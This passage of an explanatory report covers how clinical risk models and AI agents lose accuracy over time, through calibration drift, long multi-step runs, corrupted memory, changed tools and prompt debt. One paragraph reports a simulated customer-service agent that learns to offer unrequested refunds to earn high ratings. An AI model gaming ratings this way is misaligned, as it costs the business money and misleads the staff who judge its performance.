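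Suppose a laboratory changes its units, and the model gives the same patients risks of 20% and 60%. The AUROC is still 0.66, because the patients' order hasn't changed, but every stated risk is now twice the true one. If nurses visit anyone with a stated risk above 15%, they will have 200 patients to see instead of 100. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would see nothing wrong. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, a review of models for heart disease, makes the same criticism of research that reports only discrimination, because doctors base treatment decisions on patients' level of risk, not their rank.

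Analysts often summarise calibration by fitting a line, ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk and q is the rate at which the outcome occurs. Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too spread out, so high-risk and low-risk patients differ less than the model predicts. A negative intercept usually means the predicted risks are too high overall.

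A model's calibration can worsen while its discrimination barely changes. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a model of severe tooth loss, built on a US health survey from 2016, unchanged to the surveys up to 2024. Its AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. But the number of people with severe tooth loss, which almost exactly matched the model's prediction in 2016, was only 79 for every 100 predicted by 2024. A planner using the model to decide how many dentists to train would have noticed the error, but it would hardly have affected the choice of whom to examine first.

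*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a similar weakness in a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. In a simulation using several years of records, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 5.2 percentage points without retraining and 3.1 points with weekly retraining.

Discrimination sometimes declines, though. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested models of suicide risk on long hospital records. A model trained on all the pooled records up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888 on data from 2020, while one trained only on records up to 2015 had 0.824. When models were eight years older than the test data, those trained with the most stable method had lost about 5% of their accuracy on average, and those trained with the least stable method had lost more than 17%. Vela and colleagues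 also found that two models can age very differently on the same data.

*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical models, found that few studies tracked the models for more than twelve months. According to the review, calibration often deteriorates within one to three years, although the calibration slope stayed stable for about three years in one study it describes.

### Four hospital systems that nobody changed

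A test on past records gives the model complete, tidy data. In a working hospital, a nurse may not have entered a patient's blood pressure by the time the model calculates a score. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in live use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. During that time, the organisation did not change the models, their inputs, their alert thresholds or their intended use.

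System A estimates whether a hospital patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. System B estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C helps specialists in outpatient clinics reach a diagnosis, and System D uses scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. The number of predictions ranged from 68,000 for System D to 1.24 million for System A. Kopanitsa compared each system's results before launch with its results in the first six months of use and afterward.

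| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope before launch | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

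Going by its AUROC, System A ranked about 22% of pairs wrongly in the later period, up from 18% before launch. Its calibration changed much more, with the slope falling from 1.01 to 0.71 and the intercept from 0.02 to −0.36. If both later figures come from the same fitted line, about 65% of the patients it gave an 80% risk went on to need intensive care, as did about 8% of those it gave a 5% risk. Staff who trusted the stated risks would have worried too much about the first group and too little about the second.

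Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than discrimination. Systems A and B fit this well: in the first six months, their calibration slopes dropped by 0.13 and their AUROCs by only 0.01. System D fits less well, because it lost the most discrimination and the least calibration, and its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months. System C's discrimination hardly changed, and the margins of error for its first and last AUROC overlap. All four systems got worse by at least one measure, but a hospital with only System C might reasonably have been satisfied with it.

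The study also helps to separate a poor start from a later decline. Kopanitsa repeated the comparison with "early deployment" defined as the first three, six or nine months. Averaged over the four systems, the calibration slope fell below its pre-launch level by 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14. If the decline followed a straight line, the slope was about 0.05 too low on the first day and then lost about 0.02 a month. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which by the same calculation means no loss on the first day and a decline of less than 0.01 a month. These rough estimates, made from rounded averages, suggest that tests before launch slightly overstated the systems' calibration and that most of the loss came later. The monthly figures also show a gradual decline, unlike the sudden failures in some of Vela and colleagues' simulations.

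Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. The study used telemetry, meaning operating signals such as the share of inputs missing when the model calculated a score and how late the data arrived. In System A, the standardised coefficient, which measures the strength of an association, was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late data. For changes in patient demographics it was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Missing inputs had the stronger association in all four systems, although late data showed no clear link in System C. In statistical models covering several systems, telemetry explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, and population measures explained 5% to 7%.

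The missing inputs in Systems A and B were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. Without them a model has less information, and their absence may also bias its predictions. If doctors order a certain test only when they are worried, a model can learn that a missing result is a good sign. When the laboratory becomes slower, results will also be missing for patients the doctors are worried about, and the model will underestimate their risk. Telemetry tended to change before or along with calibration, and it was available immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for System C took two to eight weeks.

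This evidence shows only an association. Something else, such as a staff shortage or a new records system, could have worsened both calibration and missing data, and filling in the missing fields might not have restored the accuracy. The pooled comparison uses fewer than a hundred observations, from four systems with at most two years of monthly figures each. The systems are anonymous, so other hospitals can't look up the same products. They also come from one organisation, so the size of the decline may be peculiar to it. A single author carried out the study.

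A system in use can also distort the outcomes that researchers use to grade it. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm. Successful warnings could have made Kopanitsa's systems look worse than they were. In System A, however, the share of cases that ended in intensive care ranged only from 8.7% to 9.1%, so there is little sign of prevention on a large scale. Alerts can also make a system look better than it is. Many studies count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both antibiotics and a culture to look for infection, so an alert that prompts these orders makes its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct.

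### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, made the sepsis-risk model that did worse in hospitals than it had claimed. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Kopanitsa suggests that failures like this one foreshadow what can happen over time within a single hospital. But most of the evidence about the Epic model concerns how well it worked from the start.

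Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to NHLBI, the US government's institute for heart and lung research, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. These figures imply that only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, gives the AUROC as 0.63. Epic's own studies at three sites had put it between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan data date from soon after the model's release, so long-term degradation is unlikely to explain the gap.

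Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the research team accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects to its use of billing codes to identify sepsis. The team preferred a clinical definition, which also dates the onset of the illness differently. A hospital that switched from Epic's definition to a clinical one after buying the model would have seen measured performance drop for that reason alone.

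The other part is variation between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies and finds an average AUROC of 0.65, but results varied so much that few sites were close to the average. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external tests ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is as good as Epic's best figure. A successful pilot in one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work in another.

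Newer data allow a rough check on whether the model declined after that. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four US health systems, including Michigan's, between 2023 and 2025. All four had just switched to Epic's second version but kept the first running in the background. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so even the lowest figure was slightly above Michigan's 0.63 from 2018 and 2019. The studies used different definitions of sepsis and mostly different hospitals, so this comparison could miss a moderate decline, but it gives no sign that the model got steadily worse. The model seems to have been weak in many places all along. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025.

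The second version did better, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, after each health system had adjusted it to its own past records. It still needed local thresholds, because to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to respond to scores above 14 out of 100, and another only to scores above 37. Wong and colleagues report one overall result for each site, from the period right after launch, so their study can't show how the new version's performance changes over time.

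### What carries over to agents

An agent's language model has usually not been trained on data from the organisation that uses it. A hospital's risk model may depend on how often that hospital's doctors order a certain blood test, and it loses accuracy when their habits change. The refund agent has nothing fitted to the shop's past orders in this way. So neither the rates of decline in Kopanitsa's study nor the error curves of Vela and colleagues can serve as estimates for agents. They are more relevant to agents whose developers have trained a small model on the company's own past requests, as Seegmiller and Preum did in their experiment.

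But local conditions still affect an agent through its instructions, the examples its developers chose, the documents it searches and the records it looks up. Late data can mislead it, just as they can mislead a risk model. Suppose the warehouse used to register returned parcels on arrival and now does so at the end of the day. The refund agent checks an order at noon, finds no record of the parcel and refuses the refund. The customers and the policy haven't changed since the pilot, so comparing customer types would not reveal the problem, but counting orders without a parcel record would show the change on the first day.

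Calibration matters wherever an agent's confidence determines how a request is handled. The shop might let the agent pay refunds when it reports at least 90% confidence and send the rest to staff. If the agent's decisions at 90% confidence come to be right only 75% of the time, it will pay more wrong refunds, even if it still ranks doubtful requests below clear ones. The Epic results suggest that a threshold chosen in one branch or country may not suit another, even at launch.

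Agents can also respond to missing data in ways that risk models can't. The hospital systems calculated a score from whatever data had arrived. An agent can ask the customer for a tracking number, check again in the evening or pass the case to a colleague. But it can also treat a blank field as proof that nobody sent the parcel back, and write that into the customer's record.

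## Experiments on agents: longer runs, growing memory, changed tools

Unlike a risk model, an agent works through many steps, may keep notes on past cases, and depends on tools that other people change. Researchers have tested the effect of each, usually by varying one factor at a time in simulations. The experiments count steps, sessions or software versions instead of months, and they mostly leave out real customers and the staff who would repair a failing agent.

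### Longer runs

Suppose a task takes H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then completes the task with probability r^H. At 99% per step, an eight-step refund succeeds 92% of the time, and a 24-step dispute over several orders succeeds 79% of the time. The success rate drops to one half at 69 steps, or at about 14 steps if r is 95%.

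The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it corrected four out of five mistakes, an r of 95% would in effect become 99%.

Shubhra Mittal, in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the formula on nine models in 10,664 runs. Three of the four tasks give the agent a series of instructions to update account balances, track the value of a variable, or edit a short text. In the fourth, the agent must use a tool to follow a hidden chain, in which each link reveals only the next. The success rates on this task were as follows.

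| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
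| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Only seven of the nine models were near-perfect at two steps, although Mittal writes that every model fell from near-perfect success to near zero. Gemini did better with four steps than with two, and Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 7% to 33%. All the figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs, and Qwen's recovery would be four more successes. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but not the overall decline.

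Across all four tasks, the formula r^H fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it fits some results badly. Given Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success rate at eight steps, the formula predicts 76% at sixteen, but the actual rate was 13%. One reason may be that r doesn't stay constant within a run. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered from their first error.

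Mittal also gives an average r of 0.61 and projects from it a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The projections make sense only as averages of success over models and tasks with very different values of r. For example, if 40% of model-task combinations had an r close to 1 and the rest had 0.35, the average r would be 0.61 and the average success rate at eight steps would be about 40%. Few individual agents would come close to that average, because it combines near-certain success with near-certain failure.

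A longer run also gives the model more text to read, and earlier research found that models use long texts poorly. To separate the two effects, Mittal ran the three instruction tasks in different ways. With one instruction per turn, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the model saw the full history and by half when the history was shortened. With all the instructions in a single prompt, the odds started lower and fell by about 33% per doubling. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text. This is a good reason not to shorten an agent's history just to save money. But shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier work, so long text may still do some harm that this comparison can't detect.

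These results are a poor guide to the strongest current agents. Eight of the nine models date from 2024, and the three commercial ones are small, cheap versions. Small gains in r also make a large difference, because raising it from 95% to 99% lets an agent handle tasks five times as long with the same success rate. Mittal cites earlier research showing that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has kept doubling. The longest runs in Anthropic's usage data have also grown longer.

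The formula also has no term for time. A refund agent that needs eight steps and gets 99% of them right will succeed on 92% of its tasks in both its first week and its sixth month. Its success rate falls only if people give it longer tasks or something else changes r or the number of steps.

### Memory that fills with errors

Past tasks can't affect an agent that starts each new task afresh, but many agents have a memory that stores earlier cases or lessons. For each new task, the software finds the most relevant entries and adds them to the model's input, so the agent's performance can change with use even though the model stays the same.

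In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents with memories, built mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks.

When the hospital agent stored every completed task, it got 13.0% of its answers right, compared with 16.9% when its memory stayed fixed. The driving agent's success rate was also lower, at 32.5% instead of 40.5%, and the network agent's hardly changed. All three did best when they stored only results that matched the known right answer, with success rates of 38.9% for the hospital agent, 50.9% for the driving agent and 63.3% for the network agent.

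The researchers found that when a new task closely resembles an old one, an agent tends to copy the stored output, even if it was wrong. The agent then stores its copy, which can mislead it again. To test this explanation, they also ran the driving agent with each stored path replaced by the correct one. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the corrected and ordinary versions grew during the run, as one would expect if errors produce more errors.

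The refund agent could fall into the same cycle if it files a wrongly approved return as a success and repeats the decision for the next customer with a similar story. Checking cases before storing them would break the cycle, but label delay makes this difficult. When Xiong and colleagues also tried a language model as the checker, the hospital agent's score rose to 31.4%, but the driving agent reached only 37.0%, below its result with a fixed memory.

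Customer ratings can also mislead an agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulation in which a customer-service agent learned over 100 rounds to associate refunds with high ratings. Such an agent may start offering refunds that nobody requested. The change in the simulation was abrupt, and a shop that judged its agent by customer satisfaction might mistake it for an improvement.

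### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Many systems store general lessons instead of the original cases, and a language model updates those lessons after each task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory and had it update its lessons after each one, with the correct solutions available. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, apparently a mix-up of failures and successes.

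The researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved, so some decline on a second attempt was likely anyway. A repeat of the experiment on 33 puzzles allows a comparison without this problem. Average accuracy over ten runs fell from 55.1% after the first round of updates to 38.5% after the tenth.

Zhang and colleagues argue that each rewrite loses information. The model may combine lessons from cases that have little in common, or leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies. The refund agent might start with a note that it refunded a late parcel because the courier admitted fault, and end up with a rule to refund late parcels.

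The researchers also tested newer models in a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own memory.

| Model | Without memory | Highest score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model ended below its highest score, but this would often happen by chance, just as the best of 20 pilots tends to do worse later. Comparing the last column with the first avoids this bias. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 with its memory still scored eight points above its starting score, GLM 5.2 matched its starting score, and the other two scored ten points below theirs. If the test had 50 puzzles, which would explain why the percentages are even, ten points is five puzzles.

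In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a wrong rule can return after it is deleted from an agent's memory. The rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and the agent's memory keeps a record of the action, from which the model can later derive the same rule. Their evidence for this loop is only an association between earlier and later rules, but they tested a remedy directly. Their agent wrote fresh guidance for a task whenever it seemed useful, and either kept the guidance for later tasks or discarded it. On simulated household tasks, discarding it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% for an agent built on Llama 4 Scout, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% for one built on the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

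Agents with memory did better on average, despite the paper's title. Across three models and three types of task, a simple agent without memory succeeded about 41% of the time. Agents that kept records of their past actions, general rules or both averaged between 49% and 54%, and the agent that kept records but discarded its guidance averaged 60%. In some cases, though, agents did worse with memory than without it. Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 9.4% of simulated science tasks without memory and in 7.2% with both records and rules.

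Keeping everything unedited is also risky. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that keeps adding experience without consolidating it can lose its early gains and eventually do worse than one without memory. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that unedited records did about as well as rewritten lessons. The quality of the records may explain part of the difference. Many of Zhang and colleagues' records came from correct solutions, whereas the agents that got worse in Xiong and colleagues' study also stored their own mistakes.

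### Correct memories that the agent loses or ignores

An agent's memory can also fail when every fact that enters it is true. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, planted facts in simulated conversations and tested whether agents could still use them later. They ran over 400 simulations of 50 to 200 sessions each, with six models and ten memory systems. Accuracy generally fell over the sessions, even though the model stayed the same except in tests of replacing it.

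Some systems lost details when they summarised old conversations. Others kept the right fact but retrieved a similar one, such as another client's budget, or gave an outdated value. Agents did especially badly on questions about a series of changes, such as how many times a value had changed, even when given the full history. Their answers often remained fluent, so a supervisor skimming them might not notice that anything was missing.

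The researchers located the failures by replacing parts of the memory system with perfect ones. Suppose the refund agent answers 60% of questions about past customers correctly. Given the relevant entries from its own memory, it answers 75% correctly, so poor retrieval accounts for 15 points. Given the relevant parts of the original conversations instead, it answers 90% correctly. Another 15 points are therefore lost because the agent stored details badly or not at all, and the remaining 10 because it made mistakes in using the information. Better search would reduce the first loss but couldn't recover details missing from memory.

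Agents can often fail to use a correct memory properly. In one set of hard cases in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved entries included the correct, up-to-date value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. Outdated entries also did harm, although the effect was statistically clear for only one of the memory systems.

Zhu and colleagues wrote conversations in which similar and outdated facts steadily pile up, so how fast accuracy falls in their tests depends partly on how many such facts they included. A shop whose customers rarely change their details would put much less strain on its agent's memory, and staff could correct important records by hand.

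*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a larger decline with use, a 42% reduction in task success, but the result comes from a simulation, not from deployed agents. The study models 847 workflows in which several agents work together, using assumed behaviour for GPT-4 and two Claude models. Success was 87.3% in the stable systems and 50.6% in those that had drifted, a difference of 36.7 percentage points, or 42% of the stable rate.

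The comparison is partly circular. Rath classed systems as stable or drifted using an index that includes new types of error and how often humans had to step in, so the drifted group was bound to look worse on related measures. The simulation illustrates how small deviations might reinforce one another over hundreds of interactions, but a company can't use it to estimate how often this happens or how much accuracy its own agents will lose.

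### Changed tools

An agent with no memory still depends on its tools. The remote MCP servers that stopped working within twelve weeks in Liu and colleagues' study came from Smithery, a public hosting platform. Such platforms probably list many abandoned projects, so a company that buys its tools from established suppliers should see fewer disappear.

Tools that remain available also change. Liu and colleagues examined 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers and compared each server's first tools with its latest ones. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. These percentages cover each server's whole history, whose length varies, so they don't give a monthly rate of change.

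To measure the effect on agents, the researchers assembled 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model write 201 tasks for them. Another model then changed the servers' code over five rounds, imitating real updates. The researchers told it to preserve the tools' original functions, so the changes were milder than an outage or a removed function. Twelve models attempted the same tasks with the original and the changed servers, and a language model graded the results from 1 to 10.

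GPT-5.4's average grade fell from 7.23 to 6.24, or 13.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18, or 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell only about 5%. Three weaker models had slightly higher grades after the changes, perhaps because they had never managed the more demanding tasks. These percentages are changes in average grade, so a 14% fall doesn't mean that the agent failed 14% more tasks.

New tools lowered grades the most, by almost a full point, and rewritten tool descriptions lowered them by about 0.8 points. Removing redundant tools or settings made little difference. In one example, an agent had to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names and returned all the trains between them. The revised description included the option of looking up station codes first. The agent did so, searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains, although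 searching by city name would still have worked.

Most of the agents' additional errors were in planning and in interpreting results, and both kinds increased by about a third. Errors in using the tools' formats or choosing suitable tools rarely increased. Giving GPT-5.4 a memory of useful procedures raised its grade with the changed servers from 6.24 to 6.71, so memory can also help an agent cope with change.

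The experiment probably overstates the harm that updates do, because the researchers wrote the tasks for the original servers and discarded those that seemed hard to solve with them. Any change to the tools was therefore likely to make the tasks harder. In a check with real versions of the servers, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.56 on 86 tasks with the current versions and 6.63 with older ones, and both Claude models also did worse with the older versions. If updates were generally harmful, the agents should have done better with the older versions, so the common factor in both tests seems to be a mismatch between the tasks and the tools.

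The mismatch could be worse in a company. The agents in the experiment read the current tool descriptions at the start of every task, but a deployed agent may also have instructions or saved examples that refer to the old tools. However, a developer could rewrite those instructions, test the update first or keep using the old version. The experiment allowed for none of this, except in the trials that added a memory or a planning step.

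### Redesigned websites

Some agents use websites made for people, and a redesign can cause them to make mistakes even if the site's functions stay the same. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different periods. The content and tasks stayed the same. People succeeded in 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

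The effect on agents depended on how they saw the page. When a small open model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links, its success rate ranged from 2.6% on one version to 21.4% on another. When it read the page's underlying code instead, its success rate ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. Redesigns usually alter a page's appearance more than its code, which probably explains the difference.

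Training an agent on one version of a site made it worse at using a different version. Without training, a smaller model succeeded in 22.0% of tasks on the oldest design and 18.8% on a modern one. After training on the oldest design, it scored 23.0% there but only 9.7% on the modern one. After training on five designs, it scored 29.7% on the sixth, compared with 23.0% without training. A company that trains an agent on its current website may therefore get a good pilot and a weaker agent after the next redesign. But the six versions span decades of web design, a far larger change than most sites make in a year. Ishmam and Marino also tested only models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

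Larger models also struggle when a website behaves unexpectedly. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks, with automatic checks at several points in each task. GPT-5.2 passed 55.5% of the checks on the normal sites and 49.1% when the researchers distorted the layout. When some buttons required a double click, it passed only 23.4%. A written notice about the new rule raised this only to 29.0%. Human participants completed everything and needed less than one extra step on average.

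GPT-5.2 used an average of 96 steps on the sites with the unannounced double clicks, close to the limit of 100, so it often ran out of steps before finishing. A higher limit might have improved the result, at a higher cost. Few real websites would make such a change without warning. Bai and colleagues chose it to test whether agents can infer a new rule from the results of their clicks.

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested more common, ordinary faults, using a program between agents and websites to delay pages, return server errors or stop buttons from loading. It reports that agents' success rates on existing tests dropped significantly. Such faults can occur on any day, so they are more likely to explain why an agent does worse on a live website than on a stable test copy. They would cause a gradual decline only if the website or network became less reliable.

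### The same instruction with a different effect

Tool changes are hardest to notice when the old instruction still works. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* documents several cases besides the GitHub server that created public or private repositories depending on its version. Two versions of a Microsoft Azure server accept the same instruction, but if it omits the public network access setting, the older version turns access on and the newer one turns it off. One version of the database tool DBHub carried out a change in read-only mode, and a later version refused it.

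Comparing tool descriptions will catch some of these differences. For the Azure server, the newer description includes the setting and its default. But two versions of a code management tool had the same relevant description and handled an identical instruction differently. The older version created a file, and the newer one rejected the request. An agent that rereads every description before each task would still have no warning of this change.

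A tool can even change while an agent's instruction is waiting for a person's approval. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol prepared an instruction for a test tool and left out the recipient, because the tool's description gave a safe default. While the instruction waited for permission, the researchers updated the tool so that the default was a different recipient. All 12 instructions held this way went to the new recipient. In six control runs, where the tool stayed the same or changed only in compatible ways, the instruction had its original effect.

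The researchers chose the timing, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. The refund agent would face the same problem if its payment tool refunded one item when the instruction gave no amount, then refunded the whole order after an update. A supervisor could approve a £20 refund and the shop could pay £200, with no error message. Stating the amount every time would avoid this particular failure. Being explicit also worked in the GitHub tests, where a request that specified a private repository produced one whichever version handled it.

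## Technical debt in machine-learning code and prompts

Technical debt is the future maintenance cost that a team takes on by building something quickly. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, in which a shortcut is like a loan and the extra work it causes later is the interest. For example, when a shop discovers that its AI agent's payment tool has refunded £200 instead of £20, someone will probably add a line to the agent's instructions telling it always to state the amount. The fix takes a minute, but after a year there may be dozens of lines like it, and changing any of them safely will take much longer.

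### Google's account

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, applied the idea to machine learning, drawing on their experience at Google. They argue that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain, partly because the model is only a small part of the system. They roughly estimate that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of the model. Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018), in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, repeat the 95% figure in their study of seven projects, but they take it from the Google paper.

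The refund agent's glue code turns order records into text for the model and turns the model's answers into database entries. Developers tend to write such code around the quirks of one product, for instance by putting a model's name in twenty places, so trying another takes a lot of work.

Sculley and colleagues call another problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model combines all its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much it relies on the others. The shop doesn't retrain its language model when it edits the instructions, but the model processes them all together, so a new line about gifts may affect its decisions on ordinary returns. Improving one part can also make the overall results worse. If the agent gets 8% of requests wrong and a second model catches three quarters of the errors, 2% get through. A better agent might get only 5% wrong, but if its errors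 are subtler and the second model catches only 40% of them, 3% get through.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. The refund agent might record a reason for each return, and the finance department might count the returns marked "damaged" to claim money from the courier. If the shop tells the agent to mark some of these cases "faulty" instead, every refund will still be correct, but the claims will be too low.

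An unstable data dependency is an input that someone else may change. Even a correction can do harm. For example, if a shop's warehouse has always logged deliveries a day late, the shop may have told its agent to subtract a day from the logged date. Once the warehouse starts logging the correct date, the agent will refuse returns made on the last permitted day. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping the old version of an input until someone has tested the new one, although this costs money and can leave a system with stale data.

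Configuration debt builds up in a system's settings, such as the amount above which a person must approve a refund. According to the Google paper, engineers often treat settings as an afterthought, although a mature system can have more lines of configuration than of code. If someone raises the approval limit from £50 to £500 for Christmas and forgets to lower it, the agent's decisions will be no worse, but its mistakes will cost more.

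### Shortcuts that developers admit

Sculley and colleagues measured none of this, and they concede that technical debt has no strict metric. Later researchers have counted self-admitted debt, meaning comments, often containing the word TODO or HACK, in which developers say they took a shortcut.

*PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) examined code comments in 93,142 Python files from public projects that work with language models, a collection compiled in January 2024. Removing duplicates, licence notices and similar text left 340,840 comments. A classifier and a keyword search identified 6,042 (1.8%) in which developers admitted technical debt, and two people sorted a sample of 998 of them by hand. Only 66 of the sample (6.6%) concerned prompts, the instructions and other text that developers send to a model. Another 115 concerned model settings, frameworks, cost or training, and the remaining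 82% fitted none of the categories specific to language models. If the sample is typical, developers admit a problem with a prompt in about one comment in 850.

Two of the paper's main findings are weaker than they look. The abstract attributes 54% of the admitted debt to OpenAI integrations, but files that used only OpenAI contained 58% of all the comments, so their developers admitted debt slightly less often than average. The paper also calls instruction-based prompts particularly vulnerable because they made up about 38% of the prompts with admitted debt, but it doesn't compare this with their share of all prompts.

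*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compares 159 Python projects of each of three kinds: language-model software from after November 2022, older machine-learning software, and ordinary software. It also tracks comments that admit technical debt through each project's history to estimate how long they last. A comment still present at the end of that history counts as having lasted at least until then.

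| | Language-model software | Machine-learning software | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time to a project's first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median survival of an admission | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Admissions since removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First admissions in a file since removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

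Developers of language-model software write comments admitting technical debt about as often as developers of machine-learning software do. These comments stay in the code longer than in machine-learning software but not as long as in ordinary software. In all three kinds of software, developers removed about half of the comments but hardly ever the first one in a file. Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that early shortcuts become part of a program's structure and take too much work to undo. But a comment can remain after the problem it describes is gone, and a developer can delete one without fixing anything.

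The measurements are also rough. When the researchers checked 377 flagged comments from the language-model projects, 44% did not admit any debt. Correcting for this would lower the 3.95% to about 2.2%. The paper reports no such check for the other two groups, so the ranking of the three could change. The paper also reports that the median time before a file in a language-model project contains its first admission is 1,144 days. Only about 1,100 days passed between November 2022 and the end of data collection, so either some projects are older than intended or the figure is wrong.

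Few of the projects resemble the shop's. Of the 159 language-model projects, 101 were infrastructure or tools, and nearly a quarter of the admissions were about pretraining, the costly first stage of building a language model. But 11% of the admissions with a clear subject were about code waiting for somebody else to update a library, a problem that also applies to companies that run agents.

### How a prompt fills up

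*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) uses "prompt debt" for the liability that builds up when prompts have no owner, tests or documentation, and contain phrases whose purpose nobody remembers. The refund agent's prompts could be in this state within a year.

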